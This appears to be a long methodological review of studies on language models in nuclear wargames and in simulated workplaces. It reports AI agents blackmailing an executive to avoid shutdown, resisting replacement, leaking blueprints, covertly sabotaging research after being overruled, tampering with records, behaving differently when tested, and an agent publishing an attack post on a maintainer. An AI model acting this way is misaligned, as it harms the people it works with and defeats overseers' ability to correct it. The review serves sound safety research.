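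It is unsurprising that a model de-escalates after writing about de-escalation. The effect of temperature is more informative, because temperature is a sampling setting unrelated to foreign policy. Heads of state have no such setting, so a level of escalation that depends on it can't be a fact about them. Whoever installs an AI adviser, however, will have to choose its temperature.

Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and warn against extrapolating from such games to real events.

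### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a more elaborate game with only two countries. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more and better nuclear weapons, and Beta has the larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

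On every turn, each model went through three phases:

1. In the reflection phase, it assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own abilities.
2. In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next action and stated its confidence.
3. In the decision phase, it announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, each choosing from 30 options adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Eight options were concessions, up to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions, eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten were nuclear. Each option had a numerical value, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack, but the models received only the descriptions.

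The rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. The models saw the results of earlier turns, so they could learn how territory changed hands. Until either side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities counted as a much less escalatory threat when territory was calculated, so using a small nuclear weapon made later threats to destroy cities worth more.

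Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns. Any nuclear-level action carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that suffered the accident knew it was one. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

GPT-5.2 changed the most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Counting its game against itself, it reached the level Payne labels tactical nuclear use in one of five open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven in nuclear use would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand.

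But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while one deadline scenario included the warning "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and another followed a mention of the nuclear taboo with the statement that all options must be considered. Payne concedes that the design can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario. Separating them would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

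No model chose any of the eight concessions, which Payne finds "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The rules make this less puzzling, because a side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, and territory decided who won.

The models' treatment of accidents has a similar explanation. They mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression, which Payne compares to the well-known human bias of explaining other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. But there were 46 turns with accidents and roughly 300 nuclear-level actions, so a player who assumed that such an action was deliberate would have been right about five times in six.

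### What the 95% counts

Payne reports four thresholds:

| Threshold | Lowest action that counts | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration | All 21 games (both sides in 20) |
| Tactical use | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 20 games |
| Strategic threat | Targeting major cities and demanding surrender | 16 games |
| Strategic war | A nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 3 times, twice by accident |

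The 95% figure therefore came from two different thresholds, and publicity for the study conflated them. In King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the headline applies the figure to signalling, the opening sentence to threats of nuclear strikes, and a quotation from Payne to tactical use. Only Gemini ever deliberately chose full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level and an accident escalated it. Readers of the publicity could easily think that the models had started a full nuclear war in 95% of games.

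Even the label "tactical use" overstates what the 20 games have in common. The category covers every action from a tactical strike upwards, and two of the higher options are threats against cities, which can be made without firing a weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when sides made such threats before any nuclear use. If those were three separate games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon later, actual use occurred in 17 games, or 81%. The counts also include actions escalated by accidents, and an accident could turn the forward deployment of tactical weapons into a strike. Payne's released data should show how many of the 20 games involved a deliberate strike.

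The rate per game is also much higher than the rate per decision. The models made 658 choices in the 329 turns. Payne's analysis of deterrence lists 28 choices at or above the level of a tactical strike that were followed by another turn. The final turns, which this count leaves out, can add at most two per game, so between 4% and 11% of choices were at this level. An average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of reaching this level, 96% of games would include at least one that did. With a 5% chance, 80% would. Longer games give more opportunities, so the 95% figure partly reflects how long the games lasted.

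Then there is the small number of games. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 86% to 104% for 20 out of 21, which is impossible. A better method, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, keeps every true rate p that satisfies

|20/21 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/21)

The solutions run from about 77% to 99%. If the right count is 17, the interval is 60% to 92%.

Both intervals assume that the games were independent and had the same chance of nuclear use. GPT-5.2's two records show that this assumption is false. The intervals are best read as a rough guide to what would happen if someone repeated this tournament with the same models, scenarios and rules. They don't account for different rules, let alone real crises.

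### Models, texts or rules

Payne attributes the behaviour mainly to the models' dispositions, describing Claude as a "calculating hawk" and Gemini as a "madman". The best evidence for this is that different models behaved differently in the same scenario. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond the lowest nuclear option. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer. On this account, the training raised the threshold for escalation, but a deadline could still push the model over it.

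A second explanation looks to the texts on which the models were trained. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and that much less has been written about backing down or tolerating defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while the doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data. Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar, but said that it needed testing. (Panda and Reddie also misreport Payne's hypothesis about human feedback. They say it is that such training makes models escalate, when it is that the training restrains them.)

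The training texts alone can't explain the models' escalation, since models presumably trained on much the same strategic literature behave very differently. GPT-4-Base's many launches are consistent with the texts making escalation more likely and later training reducing it. But GPT-4-Base was also worse at following instructions and was given less of the game's history, so comparing it with the other models doesn't isolate the effect of later training.

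League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, propose a third explanation, that escalation comes from the objectives the game sets. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and they ran three small trials of a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a few runs of each:

- In the first trial the players set their own goals. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.
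- In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
- In the third, the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear use followed.

League and Dawson caution that this establishes little. Their first two trials left goals open, and all three let players describe their moves freely, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu. They don't know which of these differences from Payne's setup mattered. The menu can't explain why the third trial differed from the first two, since none of the three had one, but each trial had only a few runs, so that difference could be partly luck.

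They therefore propose an experiment with one fixed version of one model and one scenario. Players would either set their own goals or be given them by the game, and would either write their moves freely or choose from a menu, which gives four combinations. If nuclear use appeared only when the game set the goals, in both formats, that would support League and Dawson's explanation. If it appeared only with menus, the format would be the cause. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. With 100 runs of each combination, a difference of about 14 percentage points between two of them would be distinguishable from chance.

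This would take few resources and be well worth doing, but it wouldn't show which of the other two explanations is right. If the model escalated under all four combinations, the cause could be its training texts or its later training. Comparing several models, which League and Dawson propose as a later study, would show how much dispositions vary. Isolating the effect of the texts would require training otherwise identical models on different texts.

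It would not be reassuring either if models escalated because they had been given objectives, since a government that used a model for advice would presumably tell it what the government wanted to achieve. If models find peaceful ways out of a crisis unless someone asks them to win it, that is a reason to worry about how officials will phrase their requests.

### Nuclear questions without a game

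Testing models without a game is one way to see how much the game matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) does this with 151 scenarios that each end in a single multiple-choice question. Of these, 76 are about escalation and the rest are about arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping others from building them. Versions of each scenario differ in which country the model advises and, in the escalation scenarios, whether the text mentions a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, for a total of 380,560 answers.

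The escalation questions offer five choices: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The share of answers choosing a nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use nuclear force, and no other model did so in more than 2% of its answers.

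A model's answers to one kind of question did not reliably predict its answers to another. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often and refused to cooperate on arms control 69% of the time. If models have dispositions in this area, "hawkish" and "dovish" are too crude to describe them.

The country being advised made more difference than added sentences mentioning a threat to national survival and a nuclear strike. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. The added sentences raised the share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and had no significant effect for the others. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences between countries a bias, because real countries have different nuclear doctrines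 and the models sometimes cited them.

All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A fairly consistent model can still produce a figure as low as 43%, since one that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give five identical answers only 44% of the time. The team also shuffled the options before every run, so their order may explain some of the disagreement. But an official who asked once couldn't tell whether the answer was the model's usual one, and 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers.

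A fixed list of options can force a model to give an answer it would not otherwise give. To check for this, Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added and asked models that chose it for an alternative. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 about the other subjects. Most of the alternatives combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one of the 40 included anything nuclear. Two people who had helped write the scenarios compared the alternatives with the original options. For 28 of the 40, at least one of them judged that the closest original option was the one the model had usually chosen before. The two agreed on this for only 20.

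So the menu probably didn't distort the benchmark's escalation results much, although the check used only eight escalation prompts. The check is weaker evidence about Payne's menu, because a missing option may matter more when pressure builds over many turns.

### Japanese prompts and a launch that always wins

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) went to the opposite extreme and made launching the winning move. The model advises Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a ten-round contest over a resource. A launch destroys the opponent and cannot bring retaliation. Touchent told the model that its leadership expects it to win, and did not mention civilians or morality in the prompt.

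Touchent tested nine models in four languages, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch, the figures were 40% and 0%. When a launch was the only way to avoid defeat, the language made little difference (97% and 90%). Five models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

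In a further experiment, Touchent used the scenario in which Alpha was already winning and added an instruction to reason in a particular language. Touchent found that the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. With an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction itself also had a large effect, since Claude Sonnet had launched in only 40% of runs with the same English prompt without it.

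Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with their victims more than English ones do, which would support the explanation based on training texts. But Claude Sonnet's unnecessary launches also fell to zero in French, and France has no history comparable to Japan's. Gemini 3 Flash did not always launch in English, but it launched no less often in Japanese. The training texts may well contribute, but the memory of Hiroshima alone does not explain all the results.

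The simulation is designed so that launching guarantees victory. A high launch rate therefore mainly shows that a model pursued the goal it was given. Refusals to launch are more informative, because a model that refuses gives up a certain victory for reasons that are not in the prompt.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these recent studies, and its record is the best evidence about the competing explanations:

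| Set-up | GPT-5.2's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Single questions with five options | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne's open-ended games | Reached the tactical level in 1 of 5 games |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Reached the tactical level in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent's contest | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

The rows count different things and the technical settings differed, so the exact numbers aren't comparable. But a range from almost never to almost always is too wide for a fixed disposition to explain. The set-up matters a great deal, as League and Dawson suspected, and the model matters too. Given the same English prompt in the scenario where Alpha was already winning, GPT-5.2 launched every time and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. It isn't possible to say how likely language models are to use nuclear weapons without specifying the model, the goal and the rules.

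### Evidence about models and evidence about war

Panda and Reddie consider it a "category error" to treat games played only by language models as wargames. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement under pressure, whereas a game without humans provides data about models. They are right, because language models do not consistently match human experts even in a crisis without nuclear options, and nobody has compared the models in Payne's games with human players.

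Payne overstates the evidence by presenting the tournament as support for, or a challenge to, theories of how states behave. The models were almost certainly trained on the work of Kahn and the other strategists whose ideas the tournament tests, and the menu is adapted from Kahn's ladder. The models then produced text about ladders and escalated step by step, but this is very weak support for Kahn's account of real crises.

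League and Dawson accept that such games reveal more about models than about how people would fight a war, but they argue that models are worth studying for their own sake because leaders may soon make decisions with AI advice. Jensen and colleagues make a similar case. They note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, but that a model could still shape the assessments and options those humans see.

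This is a good reason to do the research, but the simulation now has to represent a model giving advice inside a government, which most of these studies do poorly. Payne's models gave orders that the game carried out, whereas people can reject an adviser's recommendation, ask again or consult someone else. The most useful experiment would give some human teams a model's advice and others none, then compare their decisions.

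A model may also answer differently when the prompt suggests it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Because the sentence mentions human values as well as a test, the drop can't be attributed to the idea of being tested alone. Other framings may make models more willing to escalate. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that launches readily in a game might therefore refuse to discuss a strike with a real official, depending on how the official's system was set up.

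### Validation without a nuclear war

No two states have ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody can check a simulated one against a real one. But past crises between nuclear powers are enough to rule out reading the 95% as the rate at which real crises lead to nuclear use. The United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Cuba in 1962, the Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, all without anyone using a nuclear weapon. If crises like these led to nuclear use 77% of the time, which is the bottom of the interval for 20 out of 21, the chance of all three ending without it would be about 1%.

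Payne raises the possibility of survivorship bias, meaning that we can study only the crises that ended safely. This would be a strong point about all-out nuclear war, which might leave few survivors to study it, but it is a weak one about a single tactical strike, which many historians would have survived. A better defence of the tournament is that its scenarios were more extreme than any of these crises, but then we can learn little from its result about the crises that governments usually face.

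League and Dawson suggest three partial substitutes for the missing data, none of which, they accept, fully solves the problem. The first is to compare the models' play with the mathematically best strategy. This would show whether a model plays the game well, but not whether the game resembles a crisis. The second is to compare models with human players, who are only stand-ins for leaders. The third is to use historical cases, but the outcome may be in the models' training data. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what was happening in the game.

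Testing a model on crises that begin after its training has ended would avoid this last problem. Researchers could record its predictions of each side's next moves and score them as events unfold. Most of the moves would be protests, sanctions, troop deployments and perhaps limited strikes, so after enough crises the model could have a track record on the lower part of the escalation ladder. Nuclear use would still fall outside the range of events on which the model had been validated, and a good record on sanctions would be no better a guide to it than Crater's record on small debris was to the damage from a large block of foam.

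Simulations of a model that advises officials can be validated in the ordinary way. A defence ministry could log what the system recommends in exercises and routine work, put the same questions to it in a simulation, and check whether the answers match. The ministry would have to test the installed system with its actual instructions, documents and temperature setting, and repeat the comparison whenever any of these changed.

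## Simulated workplaces where AI agents blackmail or sabotage

Companies already let language models read email, edit code and post in staff channels. Researchers study how such agents might misbehave by giving a real model an invented job, with fictional colleagues and documents, and recording what it does. The model itself is the subject of the study, so the main question is whether it would act the same way in a real office.

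### The blackmail scenario

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in the role of "Alex", an agent that monitors a fictional company's email and can send messages without human approval. Alex reads that an executive named Kyle plans to shut it down later that day and replace it, and that Kyle is having an affair. In the main version, Alex's instructions are to serve American interests, while the company and the replacement system have adopted a more global outlook. Although nobody had told them to, many models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown.

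In a second version, Alex has no assigned goal, and the replacement is simply a better system with the same priorities. The blackmail rates, each from 100 runs, were:

| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
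| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When Anthropic removed both the threat and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. This is good evidence that threats and conflicting goals made blackmail more likely in this scenario. But the rates for GPT-4.1 (80%) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (65%) fell to almost nothing when only the goal conflict was removed, so neither model has a single "blackmail rate" even inside the simulation.

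A related scenario gave the models a chance to leak a military contractor's blueprints to a rival. With a goal conflict but no threat to the model, all 16 models leaked them, in 4% to 100% of runs. Claude Opus 4's leak rate ranged from 2% to 84%, depending on which of eight goals its instructions contained. In the blackmail scenario, an explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, a large effect but too small to make the instruction a reliable safeguard.

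Anthropic reports that its researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. They also closed off other options by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The prompts placed the important facts close together, which may have created what Anthropic calls a "Chekhov's gun" effect, where a model uses the affair because it seems to have been mentioned for a reason. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time and did not expect these situations to be common.

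### A second set of numbers

Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests hosted by the UK government, re-implements the scenarios as *Agentic Misalignment*. The documentation lists its results for six settings beside the original results. The last column below gives the chance of a gap between the two at least as large, in the same direction, if the original rate were exactly right.

| Setting | Anthropic (100 runs) | Inspect Evals (10 runs) | Chance of such a gap |
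|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail | 96% | 90% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, blackmail | 65% | 30% | 3% |
| GPT-4o, blackmail | 15% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1, blackmail | 80% | 60% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail without a goal conflict | 86% | 80% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4, leaking without a threat | 57% | 100% | 0.4% |

Together, the new runs produced 26 cases of blackmail in 50, where the original rates predict about 34. A shortfall that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. All five blackmail rates were lower than the original ones, though each gap on its own is weak evidence of a real difference. Even the gap for Sonnet 3.7 is not very surprising, because it is the largest of five. Leaking was more common in the new runs than in the original ones, and that gap would be even less likely to occur by chance.

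Grading could be part of the explanation. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and some automatic text matching to classify the transcripts, whereas Inspect Evals uses Claude Sonnet 4 by default. A grader that was stricter overall would lower the rates of both blackmail and leaks, so one grader would have to be stricter than the other about blackmail and more lenient about leaks. This is possible because each scenario has its own grading instructions. Having both graders score the same transcripts would be an easy way to find out.

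Judging by the documentation, the code is a less likely cause. Inspect Evals notes one deliberate change from the original, in how it treats runs where the model receives the company's new goal instead of the old one, but none of the six settings gives the model the new goal. Undocumented differences could still matter. Whatever the cause, the 65% figure for Sonnet 3.7 fell by half when other people ran the same scenario, so it calls for caution even as a measure of behavior in the simulation, let alone in real offices. Their runs clearly reproduced the finding that models sometimes blackmail in this scenario.

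### An existence proof and its critics

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, defended the experiment in an online exchange with the writer nostalgebraist. Hubinger agreed that the setting was unrealistic in many ways, but argued that the aim was an existence proof, showing that models trained to be helpful, honest and harmless can do something plainly harmful without being told to. Hubinger accepted that a model may be continuing what it treats as fiction, but did not see this as an excuse, because developers don't want a model that blackmails people whenever a situation looks fictional.

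Nostalgebraist's main complaint was not the lack of realism as such. It was that nobody had set out how the test connects to harm, which would take an argument with four steps:

1. Some situation arises in reality.
2. The model therefore receives messages similar to those in the test.
3. It responds as it did in the test.
4. Its response makes the real situation worse.

Nostalgebraist found the blackmail scenario "so wildly, intricately bizarre" that they could not tell what real situation it would correspond to, or whether the model's conduct would be wrong in that situation.

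The experiment establishes Hubinger's claim, which is the easier one to show. A developer can learn that training failed in one scenario without knowing whether that scenario will ever occur. But readers want to know about the danger in real use, and for that they need something like nostalgebraist's four steps.

Nostalgebraist also tried to build a better test, and ran each of its three variants ten times. In all three, the company was switching one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model, which is how a real replacement might look. The variants also removed the suspicious rush and made the staff more professional. They changed the surname of Kyle's mistress because Claude had often guessed that she was related to the chief executive.

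Only one of the 30 runs contained blackmail, though nostalgebraist may have missed one or two veiled attempts. One variant left out the affair, so a fairer figure is one in the 20 runs where Claude had that leverage. In about half of all the runs, Claude resisted the change by describing the switch as a kind of death, telling other employees about the affair, or inventing technical reasons why the change was unsafe. Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original result because the situation was closer to ordinary use and Claude had less excuse.

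The results changed again when nostalgebraist removed a passage from the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The passage told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In ten runs of one variant without it, Claude showed no self-protective reasoning and tried to help the switch succeed. If the true rate had still been about half, ten such runs in a row would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring. Removing the same passage from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

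These experiments are small and informal, but they add more to the argument than the original 96% figure does. They suggest that self-protective behaviour can persist in a more ordinary setting and can also depend on a single instruction. A developer might well write a similar instruction, because it looks harmless. Companies that host these models could investigate how many developers do so by examining the system prompts in use.

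### Why the training failed, and what a zero now means

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later examined why Claude 4 models behaved this way. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The researchers think that when these models faced an ethical dilemma as agents, they treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on how AI characters behave in fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

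This largely supports Hubinger, since the training did have a gap, but it also supports critics who suspected that the model was playing a role. The two views are compatible because a model that is playing a role can still send real emails.

The most obvious remedy was to train models on scenarios resembling the test. When Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The near-zero rate resulted from tuning, as did the safeguards model's match with its log, and it is a poor guide to behavior in other situations.

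### The summer 2026 study

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, returned to the subject with new scenarios and newer models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They describe their method as an active search for serious misbehaviour. They devised situations in which an agent could do harm, had another AI system play the colleagues and the surroundings, read the transcripts, and kept refining the situations that produced striking behaviour. They then ran each chosen scenario 20 times with each of about a dozen models.

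In one simulated workplace, a research agent at an AI company learns that its team will go ahead with an experiment on another AI model. According to the fictional records, the agent has already objected on ethical grounds and the project's leader has overruled it. The researchers distinguished covert sabotage, in which the agent secretly changes the work and presents it as legitimate, from unauthorised intervention that the agent discloses to the team.

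Most models in this scenario were willing to override the team but not to hide it. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed covert sabotage in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models never did in 200 runs in total. Disclosed intervention was much more common, ranging from 2 runs in 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 for Claude Opus 4.6. (Lynch and colleagues call Grok 4.3's 3 in 20 the lowest rate of intervention overall, which must be a mistake if the Opus 4.7 figure is right.)

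The records given to the agent included an objection it had supposedly made before the test began. A model that continues the character it is given would probably keep objecting, so the scenario is less informative about whether a model would form such an objection by itself. This does not excuse the concealment, since nothing in the records called for it.

Another scenario tested whether an agent would tamper with company records to help a founder hide a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. Grok 4.3 had seldom interfered with the experiment. Ranking the models by trustworthiness would therefore give a different order for each scenario.

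The counts also depend on GPT-5.5, which classified every transcript, and the published error bars don't account for its mistakes. Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues shows why a grader's errors may not be random. They gave models transcripts in which an AI had refused its operator's instructions, and asked whether the AI had complied. When the prompt warned that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of cases. When the warning applied to the other label, Opus 4.8 was wrong in 3%. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11% of cases under the first warning, so it was probably a better grader than a Claude model would have been. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider justified.

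### Why a searched-for scenario cannot give a real-world rate

The rate of misbehaviour in real use depends on how often each situation arises and on how often the model misbehaves when it does. Writing s for a situation,

real-world rate = Σ P(s) × P(misbehaviour | s)

where the sum runs over all the situations the model meets. A search looks for a situation in which the second factor is high. It provides no information about the first, which may be close to zero.

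Suppose a model meets 1,000 equally common situations, misbehaves half the time in two of them, and never misbehaves in the rest. Its overall rate of misbehavior is 0.1%. A thorough search will find one of the two bad situations, and the published figure will be 50%. More runs of that situation will confirm the figure, because 50% is the model's true rate there.

Now suppose a second model also misbehaves half the time in two situations, but not the same two. It scores zero in the scenario that researchers found with the first model, so it looks far safer even though its overall rate is identical. This is a serious worry about the sabotage results, because Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a model's low rate may only mean that they did not find the version of the scenario most likely to make it misbehave.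 Opus 4.5 never sabotaged the work covertly, even though the scenario was developed partly against it, so its zero is somewhat more reassuring than the zeros of models that were not used in development.

Even within the scenario, seeing no cases in 20 runs is weak evidence that a model's rate is low. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in 20 independent runs is (1 − p)^20. That chance is 82% when p is 1%, 12% when p is 10%, and about 4% when p is 15%. Twenty clean runs therefore rule out only rates above roughly 15%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 runs. The 200 clean runs of ten models put their *average* rate below about 1.5%, but one of the ten could still have a much higher rate.

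Whether a rate of 1% or 55% matters depends on how many agents ever meet the situation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide for policymakers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes such studies as stress tests but still treats them as an "urgent warning". That seems reasonable for some of its recommendations, such as limiting what agents may do and requiring human approval for consequential actions. These precautions make sense even if we know only that harmful conduct is possible and would do serious damage. The results are a much poorer basis for any policy that depends on how common the conduct is.

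### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness can bias these results in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so the test will understate the danger. Or it may treat the situation as a game or a story in which nobody can get hurt, and the test will overstate the danger.

Anthropic's 2025 study contains evidence for the first possibility. In 500 runs of the blackmail scenario, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. These groups made up 21% and 65% of all runs, and in the rest it reached no verdict. Anthropic suggests that its main results may therefore underestimate the problem.

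The gap is large, but the model itself sorted the runs into the two groups, and whatever led it to treat an email as genuine may also have led it to take the threat more seriously. The notice also greatly reduced the behaviour the test was meant to measure, just by raising the possibility of a test. Even if every run without a verdict had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been only about 30%, compared with 86% or 96% in the two versions without the notice.

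A more direct experiment changes the model instead of the prompt. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. This is better evidence that recognising the test was reducing the blackmail, though suppressing this activity may also affect other things in the model. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, which is a second reason to doubt its near-zero score.

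In the sabotage scenario, the worry is instead that models misbehave more when the scenario looks like a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It did this more often than any other model, and it was the only one that often sabotaged the work covertly. If it did so because nothing seemed to be at stake, its rate of 11 in 20 may overestimate covert sabotage in real use. But it sabotaged covertly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible evaluation (58%) and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't (50%). With so few runs, a rough 95% interval for the difference is −36 to +53 percentage points, so the comparison can't show whether suspicion biased the result, or in which direction.

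Sorting runs by what a model writes has another weakness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models examined. The classifier may have partly picked up differences in style, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention it. Lynch and colleagues chose main examples in which the model voiced no suspicion of being tested, and they accept that this is far from enough to rule suspicion out.

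A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition, and cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that voiced awareness has only a limited effect on behaviour. That finding fits Gemini's figures better than Opus 4's, perhaps because the notice had forced Opus 4 to reach a verdict before acting. The size and direction of the bias probably vary with the model and the scenario, so no general correction is available. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

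More realistic scenarios would reduce the problem, and developers can measure how often a model takes replayed real conversations for tests. Researchers can also look at what agents have done when nobody was testing them.

### The MJ Rathbun incident

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad permission to act on its own. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires human involvement in new code and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) reported the same week.

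The post was about 1,100 words long and contained invented facts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The post publicly pressured a person to reverse a decision, which is close to the conduct in the simulations. It was not blackmail, because the agent had no secret and made no private threat.

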